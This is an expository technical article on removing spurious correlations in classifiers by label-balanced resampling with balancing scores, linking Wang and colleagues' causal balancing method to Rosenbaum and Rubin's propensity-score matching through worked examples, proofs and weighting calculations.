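# Label-balanced resampling with balancing scores as a way to remove spurious correlations

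## Spurious correlations and the idea of a balanced dataset

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually build one by standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They collect labelled examples and adjust the program's parameters until its average loss, a measure of error, is low on those examples. Any pattern that helps predict the label lowers the loss, even if it is unrelated to what the label means.

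*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates spurious correlations with photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The landscape is a nuisance, meaning a property of the input that does not define the label but may be correlated with it in the data. The correlation between landscape and animal is spurious because it can change from one environment to another, where an environment is a source of data, such as a country, a hospital or an image style.

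Nuisances can be much harder to see than a desert. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of chest X-rays. The way a hospital takes the images leaves subtle traces that neural networks easily pick up. If pneumonia is more common in images taken one way than another, these traces predict pneumonia. Datasets rarely record the traces.

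Spurious correlations persist even with larger and more varied training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces a benchmark of spurious correlations for large vision-language models, which process images and text together. It uses cases outside the contrived tasks common in earlier work. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that one such model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, reported an absent object 56% to 65% of the time when an image contained only the object's usual context. This model is fairly small, so the rate may be different for the strongest current systems.

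One remedy changes the training data but not the training procedure. If the nuisance does not predict the label in the data, a model cannot lower its loss by using the nuisance alone.

### A thousand red and green images

Take 1,000 images in two classes, half of them red and half green.

| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Class 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A classifier that uses only colour, predicting class 1 for red and class 0 for green, is right on 800 of these images, or 80%. Suppose a second collection has the colours reversed, with 100 red and 400 green images in class 1, and 400 red and 100 green in class 0. The same classifier is right on 200 of these images, or 20%, which is worse than random guessing.

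Arjovsky and colleagues built a real dataset along these lines, Colored MNIST, from images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image according to whether its digit was below 5, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in the first training environment (the proportions of the table above), 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given only grey versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In this version, the standard predictor is wrong 90% of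 the time once the correlation flips, exactly as often as colour disagrees with the label.

Even when a network has access to the shape, relying on colour is the best way to predict the labels in the training data. Suppose that in the red and green example the shape also indicates the right class 75% of the time, independently of colour within each class. Consider a red image with a shape typical of class 0. The colour gives odds of 4 to 1 for class 1, and the shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for class 0, so together they give odds of 4 to 3 for class 1. Whenever the two clues disagree, the label that goes with the colour is more probable, so the shape never changes the prediction. The best possible classifier for the first collection is therefore 80% accurate there and 20% accurate on the reversed one, the same as a rule that uses colour alone, and more data from the same source would not help.

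### Label, nuisance and environment

To generalise the example, let X be the input, Y the label, which takes one of m values, Z the nuisance and E the environment. In the example, X is the image, Y is the class (so m = 2) and Z is the colour.

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, whose method is the main subject here, assume a simple causal graph. One arrow runs from Y to X and another from Z to X: the label and the nuisance both cause the input. A dashed line joins Y and Z, and stands for a correlation that varies with the environment. In symbols, every environment e has a distribution of the form

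p(X, Y, Z | E=e) = p(X | Y, Z) · p(Z | Y, E=e) · p(Y | E=e)

The first factor is the generating mechanism, and it has no E because it is assumed to be the same everywhere. A red image of class 1 looks the same in both collections, and only the number of such images differs. The second factor causes the trouble. In the example, p(Z=red | Y=1) is 0.8 in the first collection and 0.2 in the reversed one. Wang and colleagues also let the label frequencies p(Y) vary between environments, whereas Puli and colleagues hold them fixed in an earlier statement of the same idea.

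A classifier has to estimate the probability of each label given the input, and Bayes' rule shows how the environment gets into that estimate:

p(Y=y | X, E=e) ∝ p(Y=y | E=e) · Σ_z p(X | Y=y, Z=z) · p(Z=z | Y=y, E=e)

The last factor depends on e, so the best classifier does too, even though the generating mechanism never changes. In the reversed collection, a red image gives odds of 1 to 4 for class 1, instead of the earlier 4 to 1.

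This setup assumes that the nuisance Z includes everything, apart from the label, whose effect on the input differs between environments. If one hospital's scanner blurs every image, the assumption fails unless Z includes the type of scanner. Wang and colleagues also require that the nuisance alone not determine the label. The arrow from Y to X suits object recognition better than tasks such as predicting how helpful readers will find a review, where the text comes first and the label follows from it. Such tasks have a different graph and behave differently.

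*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves a further limit on what can be learned from X and Y alone. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of environments in which a predictor based on balanced data is 90% accurate everywhere, but the algorithm, given inputs and labels from a single environment, is at most 50% accurate in some other one. The proof constructs two families that share an environment with exactly the same inputs and labels. An algorithm that beats chance throughout one family must fail somewhere in the other, and it is impossible to tell from the shared data which family is the true one. The thousand images are an example, since nothing in them settles whether the task is to recognise shapes or colours. Balancing therefore needs extra information, either recorded values of Z or several environments to compare. For example, if cows stand on pasture in 80% of one country's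 photographs and 90% of another's (figures from Arjovsky and colleagues), the difference is a hint that pasture is not part of what makes a cow.

### The balanced distribution

Wang and colleagues define a balanced distribution as one of the form

pᴮ(X, Y, Z) = p(X | Y, Z) · pᴮ(Y) · pᴮ(Z), with pᴮ(Y=y) = 1/m for every label y

In a balanced dataset, the generating mechanism is unchanged, all labels are equally common, and label and nuisance are independent. The definition does not fix pᴮ(Z), so a dataset can have many balanced versions. The thousand images could be balanced with 250 in each of the four cells, or with 400 red and 100 green images of each class, because the classes are still equal within each colour. In either version, the rule that uses only colour is right half the time.

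A balanced distribution is another environment in the family above, though perhaps one that nobody has observed. It has the same kinds of images as the training data, but in different proportions.

For the red image whose shape suggests class 0, the colour gives even odds on balanced data and the shape still gives 3 to 1 for class 0, so the best prediction is class 0. The best classifier for the balanced data therefore follows the shape, and is 75% accurate in the first collection, in the reversed collection and in any other with a different mix of colours. Compared with standard training, its accuracy is 5 percentage points lower in the first collection and 55 points higher in the reversed one. This result assumes that shape and colour are independent within each class. Puli and colleagues prove with an example that balancing can fall short when features of the input mix the label and the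 nuisance together.

Other researchers define the target a little differently. The "nuisance-randomized distribution" of Puli and colleagues also makes Y and Z independent, but it keeps the label frequencies of the family and, in their standard version, the nuisance frequencies of the training data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study joint balancing, which weights each example by p(Y)p(Z)/p(Y,Z). In the red and green data, each image in a large cell gets a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and each image in a small cell gets 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, so each cell has a total weight of 250. The definitions give the same result here because the classes were already equal in size. If the classes were unequal, joint balancing would keep them unequal, while the definition of Wang and colleagues would make them equal.

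### Why equal classes are not enough

Class balancing is a much older and simpler method that makes the labels equally common overall and ignores the nuisance. Practitioners either discard examples from the larger classes or draw more often from the smaller ones. This leaves the thousand images unchanged, because each class already has 500.

Class balancing replaces p(Y) with 1/m, but it doesn't remove the spurious correlation, which is in p(Z|Y). It picks examples within each class at random, so p(Z|Y) stays the same.

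The same thing happens in real datasets. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The three classes are almost equal in size, with 68,656, 68,897 and 68,622 training pairs. But according to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the pairs without one.

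Class balancing can also skew the nuisance. Schrouff and colleagues give an example with binary Y and Z in which P(Y=1) = 1/4, every example of class 1 has Z=1, and a third of class 0 has Z=1. Before balancing, the mean of Z is 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/2, so the nuisance is perfectly even. After balancing it is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 2/3. (Their appendix prints 1/3 in one place, but the proof below it arrives at a bias of 1/6 above one half, which is 2/3.) For two classes, the change in the mean of Z is always

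(1/2 − P(Y=1)) · (E[Z | Y=1] − E[Z | Y=0])

so it is zero only if the classes were equal already or the nuisance has the same mean in both. It can go in either direction, and sometimes it brings the nuisance closer to even. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from other hair and the nuisance is gender, it does not. The published counts imply that class balancing would raise the share of women from 58% to 73%.

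A balanced distribution can still have a skewed nuisance, since the definition leaves pᴮ(Z) free. The harm comes when resampling makes an already rare combination of label and nuisance rarer. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found this in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs on land or water backgrounds. Its training data have 3,682 landbirds, of which 184 appear over water, and 1,113 waterbirds. Discarding landbirds until the classes are equal leaves about 56 landbirds over water and reduces their share of the data from 3.8% to 2.5%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination where the model does worst, fell. The same procedure raised it in CelebA, where the rare combination is blond men. They belong to the smaller class, so all 1,387 of them are kept. Whether class balancing helps therefore depends on which class the rare examples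 belong to, which is hard to know without looking at the nuisance.

Class balancing can still improve worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues compared methods on four datasets, including these three, and standard training averaged 73.5% on this measure. Drawing more often from the smaller classes raised the average to 76.2%, while discarding examples from the larger ones lowered it to 69.6%. Balancing every combination of label and nuisance did better with both approaches, at 78.4% and 78.8%. The argument predicts this ordering, and sampling more often from the smaller classes remains a sensible fallback when nobody has recorded the nuisance.

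### Origins in matching

Balancing four cells only requires counting the examples in each. But an image style or a hospital's way of taking X-rays has no short list of values, and a fine enough description would put almost every image in its own cell. Statisticians had already faced this problem in observational studies of medical treatments, where Y is the treatment, Z is the patient's profile and X is an outcome such as blood pressure. Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 method compares patients who received different treatments but have the same balancing score, which summarizes how strongly the profile predicts the treatment. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2023) applied this matching to training classifiers. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that learn without human labels by relating two versions of the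 same image. One version, the anchor, serves as the label.

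## Balancing scores and why they work

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, applied their method to 1,515 patients with coronary artery disease, of whom 590 had bypass surgery and the rest took drugs. The treatments were not assigned at random, and the two groups' averages differed by at least two standard errors on every one of 74 measurements made before treatment. If the surgical patients did better afterwards, either the operation or these earlier differences might be the reason.

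Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with surgery and one with drugs, but doctors see only one of them. The treatment effect is the average difference between the two across the population. A fair comparison would match each surgical patient with a drug patient who has identical measurements, but such matches become rare as the number of measurements grows. P yes-or-no measurements give 2^P possible profiles, so twenty measurements give more than a million profiles for 1,515 patients. Nearly all profiles are therefore empty, and most of the others contain only one treatment.

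Rosenbaum and Rubin instead grouped the patients by a single number, the probability that someone with those measurements would have surgery. They estimated it with a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, and formed five groups of 303 patients each. In the group with the highest probabilities, 234 patients had surgery, and in the lowest group 26 did. Within the groups, surgical and drug patients had very similar measurements. For each of the 74 measurements, Rosenbaum and Rubin divided the difference between the two treatments' averages by its standard error and squared the result. The median was 10.9 before grouping and 0.2 afterwards, which is lower than the median of about 0.45 that random assignment would give.

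Imai and van Dyk (2004), in *Causal Inference With General Treatment Regimes*, give a general reason this can happen: a score estimated from a sample also corrects for chance differences in that sample. They also warn that tests of this kind can miss some imbalances, because two groups can have equal averages and still differ in other ways.

### From patients to images

The same method applies to classification after a change of names.

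| Medical study | Classification | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Label | Y |
| Measurements made before treatment (covariates) | Nuisance | Z |
| Outcome | Input | X |

It may seem odd to regard an image as the outcome of its label. But in the causal graph of Wang and colleagues, Y and Z both have arrows to X, just as the treatment and the patient's earlier condition both affect recovery. The doctors' tendency to operate on certain kinds of patient corresponds to the tendency of cows to stand on pasture. (Anyone who turns to the 1983 paper should note that its letters are nearly the reverse of these, with x for the covariates and z for the treatment.)

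### The definition and an example with three colours

A balancing score is a function b(Z) of the nuisance such that

Z ⊥ Y | b(Z)

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Rosenbaum and Rubin took this notation from *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (Dawid, 1979), which showed that a few simple properties of conditional independence underlie much of statistical inference. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) describes conditional independence as irrelevance, meaning that once b(Z) is known, further information about Z does not change the uncertainty about Y.

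One of Dawid's rules is that conditional independence is symmetric, so the definition has two equivalent forms:

p(Z | Y=y, b(Z)) = p(Z | b(Z)) for every label y

p(Y=y | Z, b(Z)) = p(Y=y | b(Z)) for every label y

The upper line is the one that matters in medicine, because it means that treated and untreated patients with the same score have the same distribution of measurements. The lower line is more relevant to a classifier, because it means that within a stratum (the examples that share one value of the score) the nuisance doesn't help predict the label.

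The best-known balancing score is the propensity score. For m classes, Wang and colleagues define it as the vector

s(Z) = [p(Y=1 | Z), p(Y=2 | Z), …, p(Y=m | Z)]

With two classes the entries add up to 1, so p(Y=1|Z) alone is enough.

To see a score at work, take the thousand red and green images again and suppose that the red ones come in two shades.

| | Dark red | Light red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
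| Class 1 | 240 | 160 | 100 |
| Class 0 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| Share in class 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The propensity score has only two values here, 0.8 and 0.2, so it merges the two shades of red into one stratum of 500 images. In that stratum, class 1 has 400 images, of which 240 are dark, and class 0 has 100 images, of which 60 are dark. Both classes are therefore 60% dark, so within this stratum an image's shade gives no information about its class. The other stratum contains only green images, so it has no colour variation to balance.

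The merger works only because the two shades have the same score. Suppose the dark red images were divided 270 to 30 between the classes and the light red ones 130 to 70. The totals for red would still be 400 and 100, but the scores would be 0.9 for dark red and 0.65 for light red. In a stratum of all red images, 67.5% of the images in class 1 would be dark, compared with 30% in class 0. Balancing the classes in that stratum would remove the link between red and class 1, but a classifier could still use the shade to predict the class.

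### Which functions are balancing scores

Rosenbaum and Rubin proved for two treatments, and Wang and colleagues for m classes, that b(Z) is a balancing score if and only if the propensity score s(Z) is a function of it, meaning that s(Z) = g(b(Z)) for some function g. Such a b is "finer" than s. Examples with the same b(Z) always have the same s(Z), but b(Z) may vary among examples with the same s(Z).

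To prove that every such function balances, suppose that s(Z) = g(b(Z)).

1. The value of b(Z) follows from Z, so it adds nothing to Z: p(Y=y | Z, b(Z)) = p(Y=y | Z). This is the entry of s(Z) for label y, or s_y(Z) for short.
2. The probability of label y in a whole stratum is the average of s_y(Z) over the nuisance values in it: p(Y=y | b(Z)) = E[s_y(Z) | b(Z)].
3. Since s is a function of b, s_y(Z) has the same value throughout the stratum, and the average of a constant is that constant. Hence p(Y=y | b(Z)) = s_y(Z).
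4. Steps 1 and 3 together give p(Y=y | Z, b(Z)) = p(Y=y | b(Z)) for every y, which is the definition of a balancing score.

For the converse, suppose that b is a balancing score but s is not a function of it.

1. Then two nuisance values z₁ and z₂ exist with b(z₁) = b(z₂) but s(z₁) ≠ s(z₂).
2. The two vectors differ in at least one entry, so for some label y, p(Y=y | Z=z₁) ≠ p(Y=y | Z=z₂).
3. Both values belong to the same stratum, and in that stratum the probability of label y depends on which of them an example has. Y and Z are therefore not independent given b(Z), which contradicts the assumption.

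The second half of the proof generalizes the case of 0.9 and 0.65. It assumes that z₁ and z₂ both occur. For a continuous nuisance, the statement needs an exception for sets of values with probability zero. Rosenbaum and Rubin deliberately omit this exception.

By the theorem, balancing scores range from the nuisance itself, b(Z) = Z, which is the finest and merges no values, to the propensity score, which is the coarsest. The three colours can be divided into strata in five ways, but only two of these balance. One keeps all three colours apart, and the other merges the two reds. The remaining three put green together with at least one shade of red, which mixes propensity scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

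The main attraction of the propensity score is that its coarse strata contain more examples, which makes partners easier to find. A finer score can still be worth using despite its smaller strata. For example, Rosenbaum and Rubin suggest matching on the propensity score together with a covariate such as sex, so that the same strata also give separate estimates for men and women. Two examples with the same propensity score can also have very different nuisances, because only the distributions of nuisances have to agree between labels within a stratum. This is part of the background to King and Nielsen's criticism of propensity matching.

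### The link with sufficient statistics

Balancing scores resemble sufficient statistics, an older concept. A statistic is sufficient for an unknown parameter if, given the statistic's value, the distribution of the full data no longer depends on the parameter. The statistic therefore leaves out only what is irrelevant to the parameter. For example, the total of a sample of counts from a Poisson distribution is sufficient for the distribution's unknown mean. Constantinou and Dawid write sufficiency in the same notation as balance, with the data in place of Z, the parameter in place of Y and the statistic in place of b(Z). Yatracos (2014), in *Simultaneous causal inference for multiple treatments via sufficiency*, identifies the coarsest balancing score with the minimal sufficient statistic, the one that compresses the data most.

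This view gives a simple test of whether two nuisance values belong together. By Bayes' rule, z₁ and z₂ have the same propensity score exactly when the ratio

p(Z=z₁ | Y=y) / p(Z=z₂ | Y=y)

is the same for every label y. For dark and light red it is 240/160 in class 1 and 60/40 in class 0, which is 1.5 both times. The label frequencies p(Y) do not enter into the ratio. Doubling the number of class 0 images would lower the score of both reds from 0.8 to about 0.67, but the two shades would still share a stratum. Class balancing therefore changes the values of the propensity score without changing which examples it groups together.

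p(Z|Y) may differ in another environment, which can change the grouping. If a second collection had more dark red images in class 1 and fewer in class 0, its two reds would need separate strata. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a separate score for each environment.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, images in the same stratum must share the whole vector of label probabilities, not just one of them. Suppose that images with a plain background have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for classes 1, 2 and 3, while images with a striped background have 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of class 1 is the same for both backgrounds. But if a stratum merged 100 images of each kind, 40 of its 50 images in class 2 would have a plain background, compared with 10 of its 50 images in class 3, so the background would still help to tell those classes apart.

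*The role of the propensity score in estimating dose-response functions* (Imbens, 2000) addresses the same difficulty for treatments such as surgery, drugs and no treatment. Imbens gave each treatment its own probability given the covariates, and noted that in general no single number can serve the purpose that the propensity score serves with two treatments. He instead estimated the average outcome under each treatment separately, adjusting only for the probability of that treatment, and then subtracted the averages. This works because each average refers to the whole population. The method is of little help for resampling, which needs all the labels in the same stratum, and Imbens considered matching less well suited to treatments with many values.

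Imai and van Dyk used the entire conditional distribution of the treatment as the score and proved that it balances the covariates, whether the treatment is a category, a dose or a combination of several variables. For unordered categories, their score is the vector s(Z). Balancing on a vector of probabilities is therefore older than its use in training classifiers.

With m classes, the vector has m − 1 free entries, so a task with 100 classes has 99 numbers to match. When treatments have a natural order, such as years of schooling, a statistical model can sometimes reduce the vector to one number, but classes of animals or objects rarely have such an order.

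### What each use has to assume

The theorem is purely about probabilities and holds for any Z, however badly chosen. Judea Pearl makes this point in *Understanding Propensity Scores*, and shows that averaging over the propensity score always gives the same result as averaging over the covariates:

Σ_z p(X | Y=y, Z=z) · p(Z=z) = Σ_s p(X | Y=y, s(Z)=s) · p(s(Z)=s)

Balancing works because, within a stratum, examples with label y have the same mix of nuisance values as the whole stratum. In the three-colour example, 60% of the class 1 images in the red stratum are dark, and the stratum contains half of all images. The product, 30%, is also the share of dark red images in the full collection.

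In medicine, this formula gives the outcomes that would follow if everyone received treatment y, provided the covariates are adequate. In classification, it describes the inputs of class y in a balanced distribution with the same nuisance frequencies as the training data.

For the medical interpretation, Rosenbaum and Rubin require a condition called strong ignorability. Let X₁ and X₀ be the outcomes that a patient would have with and without the treatment. The condition is

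(X₁, X₀) ⊥ Y | Z and 0 < p(Y=1 | Z) < 1

Among patients with the same measurements Z, the choice of treatment must be independent of how they would fare under either treatment. Rosenbaum and Rubin prove that if this holds given Z, it also holds given any balancing score, and that the difference in average outcomes within a stratum is then an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect there.

Strong ignorability fails if surgeons avoid frail patients and nobody has recorded frailty. Balancing the recorded measurements does not fix this. According to Pearl, adjusting for the propensity score leaves the same bias as adjusting for the covariates themselves, and adding more covariates can create new bias. He argues that many researchers took the balancing theorem as a guarantee against confounding, partly because strong ignorability is hard to judge in practice.

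A classifier requires the generating mechanism p(X|Y,Z) to be the same in new environments as in the training data. Rosenbaum and Rubin do not need this assumption because they estimate an effect only for the population from which their patients came. A classifier does not require strong ignorability, since classification does not depend on counterfactuals such as how a photograph of a cow would have looked if the animal had been a camel.

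Neither assumption implies the other. Suppose surgeons at every hospital avoid frail patients to the same degree, and frailty is equally common everywhere among otherwise similar patients. If nothing else differs, the outcomes for a given treatment and set of measurements are the same at every hospital, so the mechanism is stable, but the comparison makes surgery look better than it is. Conversely, a randomised trial at one hospital has no confounding, but its result may not carry over to a hospital with less experienced surgeons.

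The two assumptions are still related, because an omitted variable can violate either. Let U be a part of the nuisance that Z leaves out. Then

p(X | Y, Z, E=e) = Σ_u p(X | Y, Z, U=u) · p(U=u | Y, Z, E=e)

Even if the first factor on the right is stable, the second can change with the environment. This happens, for example, when Z leaves out the type of scanner and hospitals use different scanners. If the second factor is the same in every environment, the omission doesn't harm stability, though it could still bias a medical study.

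Both uses require overlap, meaning that every label occurs with every nuisance value. If all light red images were in class 1, their propensity score would be 1. The theorem would still hold, but their stratum would contain no class 0 images to compare them with or to sample.

The data also become available at different times. Rosenbaum and Rubin use only covariates that doctors measured before the treatment, so the outcome cannot affect them. Wang and colleagues have to infer the nuisance from the label and the image, which is like reconstructing a patient's original condition from the treatment and its outcome.

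## The resampling step and the distribution it produces

Neural networks usually learn from mini-batches, small random samples of the training data. After each batch, the training program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss on that batch. Wang and colleagues change only what goes into the batches, not the network or the loss. They draw images at random and match each one with partners that have other labels but the same balancing score, or the closest available one. Suppose for now that every training example has a known score and that exact matches always exist.

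### The algorithm

The inputs are one dataset per training environment, the balancing score of every example, a measure of distance between scores, the number B of anchors per environment and the number a of partners per anchor, which lies between 1 and m − 1. The batch starts empty. In each environment, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It draws B examples at random from the environment's data and adds them to the batch. These are the anchors.
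2. For each anchor, it draws a labels at random from the m − 1 labels that the anchor does not have. All of them are equally likely, and no label comes up twice.
3. For each of these labels, it searches the environment's data for the example with that label whose score is closest to the anchor's, and adds this example to the batch.

The finished batch has B · (a + 1) examples from each environment. With 32 anchors in each of three environments and a = 4, the batch has 480 examples in total.

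The red and green images have two classes, so a must be 1. A red anchor of class 1 gets a red partner of class 0, and a green anchor gets a green partner. Each pair contains both classes in a single colour, so colour does not help tell the two images apart.

Wang and colleagues mostly compare score vectors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They found that other distances gave similar results. The search for matches takes the most computation, which grows with the square of the dataset's size because each example must be compared with all the others. They suggest matching the examples once, before training begins.

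### How often each label appears

Consider an anchor with score b together with its partners, a group of a + 1 examples. Let p stand for p(Y=y | b), the share of label y in the anchor's stratum. The anchor itself has label y with probability p. With probability 1 − p it has another label, and then y is among the a labels drawn with probability a/(m−1). No label can occur twice in a group, so the expected number of examples with label y is p + (1−p) · a/(m−1). Dividing by the size of the group and rearranging gives

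p̂(Y=y | b) = [ a/(m−1) + (m−a−1)/(m−1) · p(Y=y | b) ] / (a+1)

Wang and colleagues reach the same formula by adding up the a draws one at a time. When a = m − 1, the term with p is zero and the result is 1/m, because every group then contains each label exactly once.

For smaller values of a they call the distribution semi-balanced. Subtracting 1/m from both sides shows how much of the imbalance remains:

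p̂(Y=y | b) − 1/m = (m−a−1) / [(m−1)(a+1)] · ( p(Y=y | b) − 1/m )

Resampling shrinks the distance between each label's probability and 1/m by the same factor. With ten classes and a = 4, the factor is 1/9, so a label probability of 0.9 falls to about 0.19. If the other nine labels shared the remaining 0.1 equally, each would rise from 0.011 to 0.090.

| Classes (m) | Partners (a) | Remaining imbalance | A label probability of 0.9 becomes | Fully balanced value |
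|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 44% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4 | 11% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 9 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 65 | 2 | 32% | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 345 | 5 | 16% | 0.15 | 0.003 |

The last two rows use the settings Wang and colleagues chose for two image collections, OfficeHome and DomainNet. The percentages make these settings look better balanced than they are. With 345 classes, suppose one label has a probability of 0.9 and the others are equally rare. Before resampling, this label is about 3,100 times as probable as any other. With a = 5 it is still 61 times as probable, so the nuisance remains a strong clue to the label. A larger a would weaken this clue further, but in real data, adding partners also adds poor matches.

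### The joint distribution

The definition of a balanced distribution requires equally likely labels and also the right mix of nuisances and inputs among the partners. The published proof goes from a label probability of 1/m to the balanced distribution without stating the steps between them.

Take a single environment, so that E can drop out of the notation, and pick one example at random from a batch.

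1. Its score has the same distribution p(b) as in the original data, because the anchors are a random sample and exact matches share their anchor's score.
2. Given the score, its label follows the formula above, p̂(Y | b).
3. Given the score and the label, its nuisance and input follow p(X, Z | Y, b). For an anchor this is true because the anchor is a random draw. For a partner it is true only if the algorithm chooses at random among the exact matches.
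4. This distribution factors into p(Z | Y, b) · p(X | Y, Z). The score drops out of the second factor because it is a function of Z.
5. By the balancing property, p(Z | Y, b) = p(Z | b).
6. The product of all the factors is p(b) · p(Z | b) · p̂(Y | b) · p(X | Y, Z), and the first two combine into p(Z).

The result is

p̂(X, Y, Z) = p(Z) · p̂(Y | b(Z)) · p(X | Y, Z)

With a = m − 1, the middle factor is 1/m, so the distribution is balanced. The definition doesn't specify the nuisance frequencies pᴮ(Z), but the algorithm keeps them the same as in the training data, so the three-colour collection would stay 30% dark red, 20% light red and 50% green.

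The random choice in step 3 is easy to overlook when writing the code. In the red stratum of that collection, 400 anchors of class 1 each need a partner of class 0, and there are 100 candidates with identical scores, 60 of them dark. If a program always returned the first candidate in the file, and that image were dark, class 0 would consist of those 100 images as anchors plus 400 copies of one dark image. It would be 92% dark instead of 60%, and a classifier could use the shade to predict the class. Checking only the labels would not reveal the error, because their probabilities would still be exactly one half.

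Members of the same group are not independent, since they share a score. This does not affect the result, which concerns the distribution of single examples. The expected average loss over a batch depends only on that distribution.

### Several environments

Each environment has its own score, so Wang and colleagues look for partners only in the anchor's environment. Red images have a score of 0.8 in the first collection of 1,000, but green images have that score in the reversed collection.

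Another option would be to merge the two collections and compute a single score. The theory allows this, because a mixture of environments belongs to the same family of distributions. In the merged data, each colour has 500 images of each class, so the score is 0.5 for both colours, and matching on it would leave the correlation between colour and class within each collection. Suppose that one collection has sharper images and that Z records only colour. A network could use the sharpness to work out which collection an image came from, and then use the colour to predict the class correctly 80% of the time. Matching within each collection prevents this, because it makes the two classes equally common for every colour in each collection.

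The training program then pools the matched examples from all environments into one batch. With full matching, meaning a = m − 1 and exact matches, label and nuisance stay independent in the pooled batch:

p̂(Y=y | Z) = Σ_e p̂(Y=y | Z, E=e) · p̂(E=e | Z) = Σ_e (1/m) · p̂(E=e | Z) = 1/m

The equal label frequencies are essential because if a method removes the correlation within each environment but keeps that environment's label frequencies, pooling the environments can bring the correlation back. For example, 90% of images in one environment might be class 1 and 90% might be red, while both figures are 10% in another environment of the same size. Even if colour and class are independent within each environment, 82% of the red images in the pool belong to class 1.

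Every environment supplies the same number of anchors, so the nuisance frequencies of the pooled batch are a simple average over the environments, in which, for example, a small hospital counts as much as a large one.

### Matching as a form of weighting

The original data also factor into three parts, p(Z) · p(Y | b(Z)) · p(X | Y, Z). Full matching replaces only the middle one. It therefore has the same effect, on average, as keeping the data as they are and giving each example the weight

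w = (1/m) / p(Y | b(Z))

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. An example counts for more if its label is rare among examples with its score.

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose a stratum has n examples, n_y of them with label y, and each example serves as an anchor once. Each example with label y then appears once as an anchor, and together these examples fill the n − n_y places as partners of the other anchors. On average, each one appears 1 + (n − n_y)/n_y = n/n_y times, which is 1/p(Y=y | b).

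Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, prove a similar result for continuous covariates, where exact matches do not exist. They study two treatments and match each patient with the M nearest patients who had the other treatment. If a patient serves as a match K times, then 1 + K/M approaches the inverse of the probability of the treatment that patient had, provided that M grows with the dataset, but more slowly. Wang and colleagues take only the nearest example for each label, so the number of times a particular example appears can be far from its ideal weight even in a large dataset.

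Joint balancing uses slightly different weights, p(Y)p(Z)/p(Y,Z). Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, prove that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on data in which label and nuisance are independent. The weight equals p(Y)/p(Y|Z), the form Puli and colleagues use. Full matching replaces p(Y) with 1/m, which amounts to joint balancing followed by class balancing.

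The two sets of weights coincide for the thousand images, but they would differ if the collection had twice as many images of class 0:

| | Images | Joint balancing: weight | Weighted total | Full matching: weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, red | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Class 0, red | 200 | 2 | 400 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Class 1, green | 100 | 3 | 300 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Class 0, green | 800 | 0.75 | 600 | 0.5625 | 450 |

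With both methods, colour no longer helps predict the class and the collection stays 40% red, but only full matching makes the classes equal in size. The better choice depends on the purpose. *Mechanism Learning* (2024), which applies a related resampling method, keeps the original label frequencies where a shift between the old and new data would do harm, and recommends considering uniform frequencies when the classes are very unequal. Wang and colleagues pool several environments, and in that setting uniform labels also prevent the correlation from returning.

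Weighting has a practical advantage over matching when the label and nuisance each take only a few values, because it doesn't require a search for matches. When the nuisance is continuous, both methods depend on an estimate of the balancing score.

### The cost in effective sample size

If each of the thousand images serves as an anchor once, the result is 2,000 images, 500 for each combination of class and colour. Each of the 800 common images appears 1.25 times on average, and each of the 200 rare ones appears 5 times. The copies add no information, so the resampled data are worth less than their number suggests. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

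(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 2,000² / (800 · 1.25² + 200 · 5²) = 640

An average over the resampled data is about as precise as an average over 640 equally weighted images, if the loss has the same variance within each of the four cells. Balancing therefore reduces the effective sample size by 36%, whereas discarding images until every cell had 100 would have reduced it by 60%.

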